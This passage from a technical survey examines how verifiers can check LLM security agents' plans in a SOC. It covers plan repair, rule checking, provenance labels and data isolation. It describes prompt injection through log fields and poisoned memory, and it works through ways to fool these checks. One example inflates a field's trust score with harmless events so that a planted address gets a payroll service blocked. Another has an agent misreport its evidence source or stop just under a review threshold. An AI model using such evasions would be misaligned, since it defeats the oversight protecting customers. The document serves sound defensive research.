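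In both cases, the verifier should test the finished plan against every rule again after the last edit, with editing switched off. If the plan breaks any rule, the verifier should withhold it and send it to a human with the records of the conflicting edits. Rule writers then don't have to foresee every pair of rules that might conflict.

### Repair, rejection and replanning

Repair can also leave a compliant plan that makes little sense. If there were no approvals on file, SOCpilot would reduce the provider's four-step plan to two steps. The filter would drop the log search because it is outside SOCpilot's catalogue. The restoration would trigger an evidence collection before being removed, and the isolation would be removed too. The remaining plan would collect evidence and block the outside address but leave the compromised server online. SOCpilot's lists also contain no targets, so the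 verifier could not distinguish the block at customer A from the one at customer B.

Rejection avoids such leftovers. When Addington's Agent-Lock blocks an action, its published control loop moves on to the next log entry. This prevents the bad action, but the loop has no step for finding a better response to the same attack.

The third option is to reject the plan, explain why, and ask the agent for another. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) does this with model checking, a method long used in hardware and software engineering. The agent writes its plan as a short program, which may contain branches and loops. The system translates the program into a finite set of states, each recording which tools the plan has used so far, and a model checker tests every path through them. If a path breaks a rule, the checker returns it as a counterexample. The system puts the counterexample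 into plain language, and the agent revises the plan. This repeats until a plan passes or the agent reaches a fixed limit on attempts.

The rules are formulas in temporal logic, which describes what must hold over time. Two of the seven that Nikolaou and colleagues wrote for a SOC resemble R1 and R4. In simplified form they are:

AF(isolate_host)

AG(isolate_host ⇒ approval_requested)

AF means "on every path, eventually", so the first formula requires every path to include an isolation. AG means "on every path, always", so the second requires an approval request before any isolation. A plan that requests approval and then isolates the host satisfies both. The agent can reach that plan because requesting approval is one of its available actions. SOCpilot's catalogue has no such action, so its verifier can only delete or defer the isolation.

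Neither formula is ready for use in a real SOC. Unlike R1, which applies only when the logs match its pattern, the first formula has no condition, so it also applies to false alarms. In one test, the agent's plan treated the alert as a false positive and isolated nothing, and CaMeLoT counted this as a violation. The second formula checks only that the plan *requests* approval, so a plan passes even if approval is later denied. A separate check must confirm approval before the isolation runs.

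To test the SOC rules, Nikolaou and colleagues made seven unsafe variants of one safe plan, one for each rule. CaMeLoT caught all seven. A simplified version of CaMeL, a Google DeepMind defence that checks each tool call as it runs, caught one. This gap is expected because the researchers designed the rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express. CaMeLoT also caught all four unsafe plans that a language model wrote when given requests meant to elicit them, such as "skip the approval". Neither test measured how often the model could repair a rejected plan, which a SOC would need to know to choose between replanning and automatic repair.

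Because CaMeLoT checks every path and treats a loop as if it could run any number of times, it may reject a safe plan over a repetition that would never happen. Some rules depend on facts that don't exist yet when the plan is made. When the researchers rewrote CaMeL's 28 policies for four sets of office, banking and travel tasks, they could check 22 fully before execution.

Systems that have the agent try again differ in how much help they give it. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes a system that discards a flagged proposal, gives the agent temporary feedback and allows a fixed number of revisions. *Soteria* (2026) returns a list of the actions available at that point. In its example, an agent handling a cancellation tries to skip a required check, receives the list and corrects itself over the next two steps. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026), which covers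 in-car assistants, comes closest to repairing the plan for the agent. Its engine identifies the actions the policy still requires and returns them ready to execute, so the agent only has to copy them into its plan.

Repair by the verifier is repeatable and needs no further model calls, but the verifier has no information about what the plan was meant to achieve. The agent can instead rebuild the plan around a correction, but it may not succeed, and each attempt takes time during an attack. Detailed feedback also helps a manipulated agent avoid review. For example, an agent that learns a fourth isolation would trigger a review can stop after three.

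A SOC can respond differently to each type of fault. Adding a missing evidence-collection step is fairly safe, so the verifier can do that itself. If the steps are in the wrong order or the plan no longer serves its purpose, the agent should try again, up to a set number of times. If an approval is missing, the plan should go to a human, because neither the verifier nor the agent can give that approval.

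### Rules about sequences of actions

An agent that executes actions may produce many plans in an hour, each compliant by itself, so some rules have to cover everything the agent has done recently. Agent-Lock has three such rules.

The first is Addington's budget, a quota of disruptive actions for each machine and account. If a server's quota is one isolation an hour, the verifier blocks a second within that hour. Per-machine quotas don't stop disruption from spreading across machines. An agent could isolate 40 laptops once each without exceeding any laptop's quota, so the provider would also need a quota for each customer as a whole.

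The second refers rapid medium-risk actions to a human:

Count(A_medium) > 3 ∧ ΔT < 60 s ⇒ ESCALATE

This rule catches sudden bursts of actions. An agent that acted every 21 seconds would never trigger it and could take about 170 medium-risk actions in an hour, so the rule needs a second limit that covers a longer period. Addington introduces the rule with an attack in which an agent stops the monitoring software on a machine and then makes a malicious change to an access list. The rule would not catch this attack, because it responds to the fourth action and the attack takes only two.

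The third rule is better suited to that attack. It requires the systems the SOC depends on to stay reachable, including the log collectors, the management server for endpoint detection and the login service. Before allowing an action, the verifier predicts its effect on a map of the network and rejects it if any of these systems would be cut off. Suppose customer A's log collector has two network links. Blocking either one alone is harmless, but blocking both would leave the SOC without logs. A check on each action alone would allow both blocks, while the reachability rule allows only the first. This works only if the map is current and shows every effect of an action. To cover the attack on the monitoring software, the map would have to treat a stopped monitoring process as a lost connection.

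Addington tested only the checks on individual plans. He lists long sequences of actions and out-of-date records as next steps, so there are no results yet for any of these three rules.

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, give a general form for such rules. They treat each policy as a function

π_j(A, P_i, s*, Σ) → [0, 1]

where A is the agent, P_i is the path (the steps it has completed so far), s* is the action it proposes next, and Σ is a record shared across all the organisation's agents. The output is the probability that the action would violate policy j. An ordinary permission list is a special case that uses only the agent and the type of action. It gives the same answer whether or not the agent has collected evidence before a restoration, because it ignores the path. The shared record matters when several agents work at once. If two agents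 each cut one of the log collector's links, neither agent's own path shows the problem.

Kaptein and colleagues propose keeping a short summary of the path and updating it after every step, so the verifier doesn't have to reread the whole path each time. For the provider, this summary could list the machines with preserved evidence, the times of recent isolations, the links already cut and the approvals received. It must also record which action and which target each approval covers. One of their example policies lets a high-risk agent take an external action if any human approval appears earlier in its path. In a SOC, approval to isolate one laptop would then also permit isolating the finance server.

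They combine the policies into one score:

v_i = 1 − ∏_j (1 − π_j)

If every policy returns only 0 or 1, a single violation makes the score 1, which gives the same result as letting any block override an allow. Intermediate values are harder to justify because the formula treats the policies as independent. Two policies that each return 0.5 for the same flaw produce a score of 0.75. Yes-or-no rules are also easier for a SOC to defend to an auditor. The framework is conceptual, and the paper reports no experiments.

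Checking the path so far works for rules that forbid something, because the verifier can refuse the action that would break the rule. It works less well for rules that require something, such as eventually closing or escalating every ticket the agent opens. No single action breaks such a rule, since the agent could always comply later. The underlying limit, as the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) notes, is that a runtime check cannot verify actions the system has not yet generated. A SOC can check for the required action in the proposed plan and again when the agent reports that it has finished. It can also add a deadline. If the rule is to isolate a host within ten minutes of a reverse shell, a program can check after ten minutes and alert a human if the host is not isolated.

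### When the plan or the facts change

A plan that passed every check may break a rule an hour later. The agent may have replaced a step after reading the results of a log search. Even if the plan is unchanged, the maintenance window may have closed, or someone may have reclassified the server as critical. Both the result of a check and an analyst's approval apply only to the plan and circumstances that were reviewed.

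Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents*, build this expiry into the permission itself. A person first approves a structured description of the task, with its permitted sequences of actions, its resources and its outstanding obligations. The agent may then break the task into smaller goals and revise them, but each revision needs a permit before it takes effect. The permit records four version numbers:

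v = (η, ν_P, ν_S, κ)

Version numbers identify the approved task, the policy, the relevant facts and the current arrangement of goals. When someone changes the policy or a relevant fact, the corresponding number rises, old permits stop working and the system suspends the task until it has rechecked the remaining work. The agent's permitted actions also change the facts, but they do not suspend the task because the system updates its records in the same step.

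The system reserves one exact action under a current permit, then compares the action and the versions a second time just before the action runs. If the maintenance window closes between reservation and execution, the reservation lapses.

Zhu and Wang judge a revised plan by what the agent has already done. If L is the set of permitted sequences and t is the sequence completed so far, the new plan must fall within

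t⁻¹L = {u | tu ∈ L}

This is the set of continuations u that form a permitted sequence when added to t. Suppose the approved task allows the sequence collect, isolate, restore, and the agent has already collected the evidence. A revised plan to isolate and then restore passes, but a plan to restore right away fails because it skips isolation. A verifier that ignored the completed step could wrongly reject the first plan for not collecting evidence, or add a second collection step. Checking against the history also keeps limits in force. If replanning reset the count of isolations, an agent could isolate any number of machines by revising its plan often enough.

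The test used 48 pairs of cases, each with one acceptable and one unacceptable version. The system completed all the acceptable cases and stopped all the unacceptable ones. A simple list of permitted actions let 44 of the unacceptable cases finish. A much stronger baseline, which examined the full history and every planned continuation, still let 11 finish. Five of these used out-of-date permits, five extended the task to resources outside its scope, and one combined subtasks without the required evidence. So even with a complete record of the agent's actions, a verifier needs to check that its other facts are still current.

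The perfect score calls for some caution because Zhu and Wang built the cases around the kinds of change that their system checks, and no language model proposed the revisions. The results show that the mechanism works as designed on those cases. They don't measure how often a SOC agent would produce such changes or how many harmless revisions it would have to resubmit.

A SOC must also decide which facts to track. If every edit to the inventory raised the version number, a large customer's tasks would be suspended all day. If too few facts were tracked, the agent could isolate a server an hour after it became critical. It is reasonable to start with the facts used to check each step against the rules. For isolating the finance server, these are its inventory entry, the maintenance calendar, the approval and the approver's authority to give it.

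Zhu and Wang also assume that one person or organisation has authority over the whole task, and their design rejects attempts to combine tasks with different authorities. The provider's plan includes actions at two customers, each with its own approvers, so the provider would have to split it into one task for each customer. A change in customer B's approval would then not affect the work on customer A's server.

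### Checking everything again or only what changed

After a revision, a verifier can recheck the whole plan or only the parts that the change affects. Zhu and Wang designed their permits to support partial rechecking, but they do not claim that it is always faster. They describe full rechecking as a strong baseline that may suit small plans.

The cost of a full check depends mainly on how many orders of events it has to consider. A plan with four steps in a fixed order has one. If several branches run at the same time, with lengths ℓ₁ to ℓ_m, the number of possible orders can reach

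(ℓ₁ + … + ℓ_m)! / (ℓ₁! × … × ℓ_m!)

Two branches of three steps each can interleave in 20 ways, and four such branches in 369,600. Zhu and Wang's checker stops when a combination exceeds 4,096 sequences and returns "indeterminate", which blocks the action. Checks below such limits are fast. In Zhu and Wang's main set of cases, the median time to authorise a revision was about 84 microseconds on a desktop computer. Agent-Lock's rule checks took longer, averaging 54 milliseconds, but Addington compares this with the two to five seconds the language model takes to produce a proposal. Rechecking a short plan in full would add little to that wait.

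Incremental checking can also miss a connection between steps. Suppose the provider's agent drops the block at customer B and proposes isolating a second server at customer A instead. The new step doesn't change the order of work on the finance server, so a verifier might check the second server alone and approve the step. But both isolations count against the same customer budget, and together they might cut off a log collector. An incremental check is safe only if it identifies every rule that links the changed step to the others. For plans of a few steps, rechecking the whole plan is simpler and avoids that risk. The verifier can still keep running totals for budgets and past actions so it doesn't have to reread the agent's entire history with every revision.

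## Checking what authorised an action: source authorisation

Source authorisation requires that whatever caused an action had the authority to cause it. A plan can follow every rule about order, approval and budgets and still do what an attacker wants. For example, the provider's agent took the outside address in its fourth step from a log entry. If an attacker wrote that entry, the address may belong to customer A's payroll service, and blocking it would stop the company from paying its staff.

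### Orders, reading and evidence

Discussions of source authorisation often run three questions together: who may give the agent orders, which data sources it may consult, and which evidence is trustworthy enough to justify an action. One source can get a different answer to each. An agent has to read web logs to do its job, but no log entry should be able to give it an order, and some log fields are too easy to fake to justify cutting off a server. The provider might answer the questions like this:

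| Source | May it give orders? | May the agent read it? | What can it justify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst on duty | Yes, within the analyst's role | Yes | Actions that the role covers |
| Alerting system | Only to start an investigation | Yes | Searches and evidence collection |
| Firewall's record of a connection | No | Yes | A block, if a second source agrees |
| Browser name in a web log | No | Yes | Further searches only |

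How far a log field can justify an action depends on who could have written it. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026), a study of planted instructions in security logs, lists browser names, web request addresses, domain names, email headers and attempted usernames among the fields that an attacker can choose. A firewall's own record of which machines connected is harder to forge. But an attacker who controls the finance server can open a real connection from it to the payroll service, and the record, though accurate, could still mislead the agent.

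### Four properties of a secure action

A command to delete a file is routine if the file's owner gave it, and an attack if it came from a web page that the agent was reading. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, therefore judge an action together with its context, which includes the user's request, the steps so far, the agent's memory and the sources that are currently authenticated. A secure action has four properties:

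- *Task alignment*: the agent may pursue the user's objective, and the steps so far still serve it.
- *Action alignment*: this particular action serves that objective.
- *Source authorisation*: the instructions behind the action came from authenticated sources.
- *Data isolation*: the action moves data only where the rules permit.

All four must hold at every step, because text that the agent read earlier can corrupt a later action.

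*Position* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that violates all four properties. A help-desk agent is investigating why a user named Bob cannot log in. One support log entry, from a spoofed sender, claims that Bob is a verified administrator who needs higher privileges to test the login. The agent accepts the claim, changes its goal to giving Bob those privileges, and runs the command to do so. It then stores "Bob has admin" in its memory, and a later session relies on the note. A check on any of the four could have interrupted the attack, but only the source check could have done so before the goal changed.

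Siu and colleagues argue that a filter for suspicious wording cannot replace a check on what authorised an action, because the same words can be a legitimate request. One of them reviewed all 45 planted tasks in two public benchmarks and found a plausible situation for each in which a real user would ask for the same thing. Likewise, "block this address" reads the same whether an analyst typed it or an attacker put it in a log.

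### The source condition

Checking source authorisation takes two functions. The first, I, takes an action and everything in the agent's context, and returns the inputs that acted as instructions. The second, L, maps each input to the sources it came from. In simplified notation, the condition for an action *a* is

∀x ∈ I(a), ∀s ∈ L(x): s ∈ S_auth

For every input x that led to the action, every source s of that input must belong to S_auth, the set of authenticated sources. Siu and colleagues call I and L oracles because they define what a perfect checker would compute. Nobody can yet compute I exactly for a language model, because that would require tracing which words in its context caused a given output.

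The formal definition of an instruction covers any input that caused the action. A log entry that contains only an address is therefore an instruction if it led the agent to block that address. Under the position paper's narrower definition, which concerns who issued the command, the address is just data. The difference matters because an attacker does not need to write a command to get an address blocked. Requests that look like an attack and mention the payroll service's address may be enough.

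An authenticated source also isn't necessarily authorised. Suppose a user asks an agent for all employees' salaries, which the agent can access but the user cannot. Siu and colleagues class this as a failure of source authorisation, and security engineers call it the confused deputy problem. The formula would still pass the request, because it checks only that the user is authenticated. At the provider, an analyst who works only for customer A could use the agent's wider access to search customer B's logs. The verifier therefore has to check each order against the permissions of the person who gave it.

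### A strict reading and a looser one

The condition above is the strict reading. In their full definition, Siu and colleagues relax it:

∀x ∈ I(a), ∀s ∈ L(x): s ∈ S_auth ∨ H_a(a) = 1

A third oracle, H_a, returns 1 if the action serves the user's objective. An unauthenticated source may now cause an action as long as the action serves that objective, because users often delegate to outside content. For example, a cook who tells an agent to follow a recipe wants it to obey "bake at 350°F", although the recipe's website has no authority.

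In the full definition, however, the relaxed clause has no effect. The definition separately requires H_a(a) = 1 as its test of action alignment, and any action that passes that test also passes the relaxed source condition, whoever caused it. In one of the framework's examples, a user asks an assistant to order ingredients, and the recipe page contains the text "use payment method ending in 9876". Paying for the ingredients serves the task, so H_a is 1. Siu and colleagues still call this a violation because only the user may choose the card, but the relaxed condition, unlike the strict one, does not catch it.

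The two readings also give very different results for the provider's plan if an analyst asked the agent to investigate the alert and contain any attack, and the outside address came from the browser name in a web request. The table covers only the source check, so the rules on order and approval would still apply.

| Proposed step | What led to it | Strict reading | Looser reading |
|---|---|---|---|
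| Search the logs | The analyst's request | Allow | Allow |
| Restore A's server | Log entries that suggest a compromise | Block | Allow if restoration counts as containment |
| Isolate A's server | The same log entries | Block | Probably allow |
| Block the address at A | The browser name | Block | Probably allow |
| Block the address at B | The browser name | Block | Depends on whether the task covers B |

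Under the strict reading, the agent can do little except search. The same would be true in most incidents, because the evidence of an attack nearly always includes something the attacker wrote or triggered. The looser reading lets the agent respond, but it relies on a judge, probably another language model, to approximate H_a. The judge should detect that "whitelist my address" does not serve containment, but is much less likely to detect that the address to be blocked belongs to the payroll service, because blocking an address from a suspicious request looks like what the analyst asked for.

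Some evidence supports checking alignment. Siu and colleagues compare published results on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office, banking and travel tasks while reading planted instructions. Two defences that they class as approximations of H_a cut successful attacks by 86 and 88 per cent. One of these, a detector of planted instructions, also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 69.0 to 41.5 per cent. Marking untrusted text with delimiters, or repeating the user's request, cut successful attacks by at most 28 per cent. But both methods leave the decision to the model that the attacker is trying to mislead, so their poor results do not show how well source labels would work if a separate program enforced them.

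The choice can vary by action. In the position paper, an operator can adjust strictness for each property. A SOC could accept weak sources for searches, which are easy to undo, and require much stronger ones for isolating a server.

### CyberLLM's guard

Petrovic, Jeddou and colleagues (2026), in *CyberLLM*, took the strict reading when they built a system that finds vulnerabilities in car software and responds to them. Before any step runs, a guard checks the four properties with ordinary program code. The objective must be on an allowed list, and a fixed table must show that this kind of action fits the objective. Every input to the action must come from an authenticated source, and the action may write only to trusted destinations.

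A separate language model then judges whether the action serves the objective. The guard combines its answer with the fixed table:

action_ok = static_map_ok ∧ H_a_ok

The judge can therefore only make the verdict stricter, as recommended earlier. The guard also checks the whole plan for harmful combinations. When one agent hands a subtask to another, the second agent inherits the objective but not the first agent's trusted sources.

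Escalating after a refusal, as this design does, would be risky in a SOC. The system plans again and raises its response by at least one level on a scale from soft to hard. If the guard refused an action because an unauthenticated source had caused it, the refusal is no reason to try a stronger one. At the provider, if the guard rejected a proposal to block an address, the system could propose isolating the server on the same weak evidence. The guard would check that proposal too, but any gap in its rules would let through a more damaging action.

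Petrovic and colleagues evaluated the system by planting 47 vulnerabilities in nine software modules and counting how many it found. It found 16 with fixed rules alone and about 33 with a language model added. This did not measure the guard, and they do not report how many harmful actions it stopped or how many useful ones it refused. Their conclusion that the system never commits an unsafe action without approval therefore rests on the design alone. For a SOC, the number of useful actions refused is just as important, because the main objection to the strict reading is that it blocks too many of them.

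### Labelling data on arrival

Either reading depends on a reliable record of where each input came from. The system has to attach this provenance label when the data arrives, before the agent reads it. CyberLLM requires every input to have a named source and one of four trust levels: authenticated, external, tool or memory. Addington's Agent-Lock labels individual fields and removes or neutralises text that looks like an instruction. Labelling by field suits logs better, because a single web log entry contains both the server's timestamp and a browser name supplied by the visitor. With one label for the whole entry, the verifier would have to either trust the visitor's text or distrust the timestamp.

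The label should identify both who wrote the content and which system delivered it. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) draws this distinction for tools. Authentication shows which tool returned a result, but if the tool read outside data, its output takes the label of its least trusted input. For example, a browser name retrieved from the provider's log store is still text written by a visitor, even if the log store is fully authenticated.

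A source field that the agent fills in itself does not prove where the evidence came from. When Agent-Lock's published code checks a request to block an address, it reads the name of the evidence source from the agent's own proposal and looks up the trust score for that name. An agent that took the address from a browser name could write "EDR" in the field and receive the EDR's score. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) also relies on the agent's account, since it requires the model to fill in the source of each argument. A model that has followed a planted instruction may also misreport its source.

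*ToolFence* (2026) gives the work to a controller outside the model, which determines whether each argument came from the user, a named tool or the model itself. Agent-Lock could do something similar with little change, because its schema already asks for a reference to a log entry. The verifier would follow these steps:

1. Fetch the entry from the log store, using the reference in the proposal.
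2. Confirm that the proposed address appears in the entry.
3. Read the label that the system stored with that field.
4. If the reference is missing or matches several entries, use the least trusted label among the possible matches.

The agent can still cite a poor piece of evidence, but it can no longer describe a browser name as an EDR record.

### Keeping labels through summaries and memory

A label is easily lost when a model rewrites the text it belongs to. This is likely in long investigations, where the system has to shorten the conversation to fit the model's limits. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) examines authorisers that derive an agent's permissions from the user's request. After the conversation is shortened, such an authoriser may mistake a summary that quotes the user for the user's own words. Suppose the provider's summary reads "The analyst asked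 us to contain the attack and block the addresses in the logs". The instruction to block the addresses may have come from a log entry, but it would now appear to come from the analyst. The provider can avoid this by storing the original request separately and having the verifier read only that copy.

For text that the agent writes, *Kairos* (2026) uses a cautious rule. When values with different labels are combined, the result takes the lowest integrity among them, and anything the agent writes to storage inherits the combined label of everything it has read so far. If the agent has read inputs x₁ to x_n, the label of its output is

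ℓ(output) = min(ℓ(x₁), …, ℓ(x_n))

The rule gives an agent's notes the lowest label of anything the agent has read, because no outside program can tell which inputs shaped a model's words. In a SOC, the agent will read attacker-written text within minutes, and all its notes from then on will have the lowest label. Applied strictly, the rule would never let the agent act on those notes. Exact values are easier to handle than conclusions. The verifier can match an address in the agent's proposal to the original firewall record and use that record's label, but the agent's opinion that the address is malicious keeps the lowest label.

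The problem can recur in later incidents if the agent stores untrusted text in its memory. Siu and colleagues describe a malicious document that falsely states that a user named Alice has temporary administrator rights. The agent stores this claim, and when Alice later asks for access to a database, the agent grants it. *MemLineage* (2026) attaches the label to the memory entry, so the label remains when the model rewrites the entry or a new session starts. It also protects the label cryptographically, because otherwise anyone who could write to the memory store could change it.

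CyberLLM signs its memory entries as well, and checks an entry's signature and source before using it. A valid signature shows that the system wrote the entry and nobody has altered it, but not that the entry is true. If an attacker fools the provider's agent on Monday, the system will sign the false conclusion, and the signature will still be valid on Friday. The entry therefore also needs a label that shows which logs the conclusion came from.

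Without some way to raise a label, the agent could never act on evidence that a human has checked. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* allows a label to be raised only through a system-recorded event tied to a particular person, target, action, risk level and scope. For example, an analyst at the provider could look up the outside address and confirm that it is hostile. That confirmation would support blocking the address at customer A but not at customer B, and it would not make other browser names more credible.

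### Tool output never speaks for the user

The verifier also has to keep what the user asked for separate from what the agent read. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (Yu, 2026) describes a gate that stores the two separately and rebuilds both from the conversation before each tool call. Nothing in a tool's result can enter the store for the user's requests, so a planted sentence such as "the user has approved this payment" cannot satisfy a rule that requires the user to have named the recipient.

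But two kinds of planted request can still pass. One gate rule checks only whether the user requested some change, so a planted change may pass once the user has asked for a different one. A payment rule accepts anyone already in the account's history. A SOC could easily make similar mistakes. If the analyst asks the agent to "block the addresses involved", a rule that checks only for a request to block will accept any address an attacker supplies. If the verifier treats every address seen in the logs as known, an attacker can make an address known by sending a request that contains it.

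Requiring the user to name every target would close these gaps, but it also prevents some useful work, as the NOMOS test in an office messaging system showed. On AgentDojo tasks with planted instructions, Yu's gate stopped the attacks that had succeeded without it, but the share of tasks completed fell from 35.5 to 32.2 per cent overall and from 33.3 to 19.0 per cent in the travel tasks.

*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) offers a way between the extremes by asking who has authority over each protected field of a tool call. Outside content may inform an action without having the right to set all its details. In its example, a bug report may explain a fault but should not rewrite the rules by which a company tests its software. The provider could divide its address block like this:

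- Only the analyst's request or a written response rule can cause a block at all.
- A log field may supply the address, if the evidence for it is strong enough.
- The customer comes from the alert's own record, which here names only customer A.
- The approval comes from the approval system.

This division permits more than the strict reading, because logs can still supply targets. It also stops a log entry from extending the block to customer B, an extension that a judge of alignment might well have accepted as helpful. Someone still has to define these permissions outside the conversation. In *AGATE* (2026), the operator declares in advance the permitted tools, their scope and how approvals are handled, and no text the agent reads can add to them.

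### Signed requests

The verifier must also know that a request really came from the agent or analyst named in it, and that nobody changed it on the way. Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Authenticated Workflows*, attach a cryptographic signature to every request:

Invocation = (Args, Policy, MAC)

MAC = Sign(K, Args ‖ Policy)

The sender uses a secret key to sign the arguments together with the identifier of the governing policy. The receiver verifies the signature, checks that the policy identifier is correct, and then evaluates the policy. If an attacker changes "customer A" to "customer B" in transit, the signature no longer matches. Each request also has a sequence number, so the receiver can reject copies of old requests.

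The tool also signs its result. A later step can use that signature as proof that an earlier step finished, which would give the provider a reliable record that evidence was collected before a restoration. When one agent delegates work to another, the receiving agent may do only what both the delegating agent's grant and its own permissions allow. Rajagopalan and Rao measured about 0.1 milliseconds to create a signature and slightly less to verify one, so signing adds little delay.

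A signature proves where a request came from, but the rules may still forbid the request. In an example from the same paper, a poisoned document causes a model to request a file of passwords. The signature is valid because the model did make the request, but a policy that denies access to password files blocks it. Likewise, an agent that has read a planted address will produce a properly signed request to block the payroll service.

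Rajagopalan and Rao ran 174 cases based on eleven attack patterns and report that the system stopped every attack and blocked no legitimate request. By their own classification, policy rules stopped ten of the patterns, and cryptography alone stopped the other, an attack on login sessions. Rajagopalan works for MACAW Security, a company in this field, and the two researchers chose the cases, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how the system would handle attacks that their policies did not anticipate.

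### Agent-Lock's trust threshold

Labels record where evidence came from, but someone must still decide how much evidence is enough. Agent-Lock's provenance registry contains trust estimates, written τ, that range from 0 to 1. A disruptive action on any machine outside Tier-0 needs evidence with τ at or above a threshold.

Addington tested this check on ten synthetic incidents whose logs contained planted instructions. None of the ten attacks succeeded with the check on, but eight did with it off, because the verifier approved the correctly formatted actions.

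The size of the effect is uncertain, though. Zero successes in ten cases is compatible with a true success rate of about one in four. The planted text came from browser names that already had a low score, and the test did not include an agent that misreported its source. The result is also hard to reconcile with the paper's main test, where a version with only the schema check let through violations in 18 per cent of a group containing these ten cases and five others. Eight successes among the ten would put that group above 50 per cent, so the two tests must have counted success differently.

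The scores in Agent-Lock are meant to change with experience. After an action, the system labels the outcome good or bad, depending on whether later findings confirmed the evidence and whether the action was safe. It then updates the score:

τ_new = (1 − η)τ_old + η·g

Here g is 1 for a good outcome and 0 for a bad one, and the rate η sets how quickly the score moves. Addington gives no values for the rate or the threshold, so take an invented case with a starting score of 0.6, a rate of 0.1 and a threshold of 0.8. After *n* good outcomes in a row, the score is

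τ_n = 1 − 0.4 × 0.9ⁿ

Six good outcomes bring the score to 0.787, just short of the 0.8 threshold. The seventh brings it to 0.809, so the source can now justify disruptive actions. One bad outcome then multiplies the score by 0.9, lowering it to about 0.73. Three more good outcomes raise it above 0.8 again.

An attacker who can supply harmless events can easily produce seven good outcomes. The attacker could send seven simple scans from disposable addresses, each of which produces an accurate log entry. If the agent responds with a low-impact action, such as extra monitoring, the evidence is correct and the action is safe. The eighth entry names the payroll service, in a field whose score is now high enough to justify a block. Because the score is attached to the field rather than to the person writing in it, the attacker can also benefit from good outcomes that other visitors produced.

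The attacker can repeat this by placing four harmless events before each harmful one. The score then settles into a cycle that reaches 0.84 just before every harmful event, so each one passes. The score roughly follows the recent share of good outcomes, so a threshold of 0.8 allows about one bad outcome in five. An attacker can also use the rule to discredit a useful sensor, since three bad outcomes in a row lower even a perfect score to 0.73, below the threshold.

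Addington's proof that learning cannot weaken safety covers only two claims. Tier-0 machines stay protected because their rule ignores trust scores, and a bad outcome can only reduce the set of actions allowed elsewhere. The proof does not cover good outcomes, which enlarge that set and which an attacker would try to produce. The experiments did not test the update rule.

The attack would be harder if the system capped the score of any field that outsiders can write, so that no record of good behaviour could lift it over the threshold. The system could also count only outcomes that an analyst has confirmed, and require a second source that the same attacker could not easily have influenced. It would be safer still if the system used scores only to remove authority. *AgentCap* (2026) keeps a trust state for each agent instead of each source, and withdraws the agent's permissions or sandboxes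 it when the state crosses a threshold.

With a cap in place, the browser name could not justify the provider's block by itself. The verifier would have to find the outside address in the firewall's records and check it against a list of customer A's business partners. If the finance server did connect to the address and no partner uses it, the block at customer A could proceed to the approval rules. If the address belongs to the payroll service, the verifier should send the proposal to a human, because a real connection from a compromised server to a partner could be an attack or routine payroll traffic.

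## Checking where data may go: data isolation

Data isolation is meant to keep evidence from going to the wrong customer, even when the evidence has passed every check on its source. Suppose an analyst at the provider has confirmed that the outside address is hostile. Blocking it at customer B would still use something the provider learned from customer A's logs, and A's contract may forbid that.

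### The isolation condition

Siu and colleagues put the permitted flows in a relation R, which is a set of ordered pairs. If the pair (s, s′) is in R, data from source s may go to destination s′. For a tool call that sends an argument x to a set of destinations D, the condition is

∀s ∈ L(x), ∀s′ ∈ D: (s, s′) ∈ R

L is the function from the previous section that maps an input to its sources. Data from every source must be allowed to go to every destination, so one forbidden source-destination pair blocks the call. If a weekly report draws on both customers' logs, the provider can't send it to either customer, because neither may receive the other's data. Unlike the looser source condition, this one makes no exception for actions that serve the user's objective.

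Siu and colleagues give the example of a cooking assistant that stores one user's grocery budget and mentions it to another user in a later session. They point out that current benchmarks usually reset the agent between tasks, so they would not detect this leak.

The relation records both where data may flow and who may access a resource, which can cause mistakes. For example, the pair (user A, calendar A) lets user A open the calendar, but reading the calendar moves data the other way, from the calendar to the user. A SOC should keep access rights and permitted flows in separate lists.

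For the provider, the permitted flows might look like this:

| From | To customer A | To customer B | To the shared case system | To an outside model vendor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer A | Yes | No | A's cases only | After redaction |
| Customer B | No | Yes | B's cases only | After redaction |
| Shared case system | A's cases only | B's cases only | Within one customer's cases | After redaction |
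| Outside model vendor | Replies based on A's data | Replies based on B's data | Cases of the same customer | No |

The case system can't be a single entry in R, because both customers' data must be able to enter and leave it. If it were, an agent could copy a log record from A into a case and then send the case to B, and each step would be permitted. To prevent this, the copied record has to keep its provenance label, "customer A", wherever the system stores it.

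A model's reply needs a label too. As with trust labels, the cautious choice is to give it every source in the prompt:

L(reply) = L(x₁) ∪ … ∪ L(x_n)

Under this rule, an agent that has read both customers' logs can't write to either customer. The provider can avoid the problem by starting a new session, with an empty context, for each customer.

### The log search and the block

The first step in the provider's plan is a log search that doesn't specify a customer. The condition above covers only what the agent sends. Here that is a search term, which the log store may receive. But the results could include customer B's logs, so the verifier has to treat them as a second flow, from the owner of each log entry to an investigation for customer A. It can restrict the search to A's logs and allow it, or block the search and ask the agent to specify a customer.

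In *Securing the Agent*, a study of document search on systems that several tenants share, Arceo and Narsing (2026) decide against letting the agent read everything and relying on a check of what it writes. They assume that a model may leak anything it receives, so the system has to remove forbidden data before building the prompt. The assumption is sensible, because a check on the output would have to recognise B's data even after the model had paraphrased it.

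The fourth step contains two flows. The first sends the address from customer A's logs to A's firewall, which R permits. The second would send the same address from A to customer B, which R forbids, so the verifier blocks that part of the step.

The second block could reveal more to B than an address. Firewall rules often include a comment, and the agent might write "seen in the attack on customer A's finance server". Even without a comment, the address could reveal which supplier A uses if it belongs to A's payroll service. Attackers also register domain names that imitate their victims' names, so a blocked domain may contain A's name.

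### Releasing an attacker's address

But attackers reuse addresses, so forbidding the flow would leave customer B exposed to an address that its own security provider already knows is hostile.

An explicit release rule can permit the useful part of this flow. The rule leaves A's logs off limits to B but lets the system create a new record from them, which belongs to the provider's own list of indicators. An indicator is a technical sign of an attack, such as an address or a file's fingerprint. R then needs one more pair, (provider's indicators, customer B). The rule might set these conditions:

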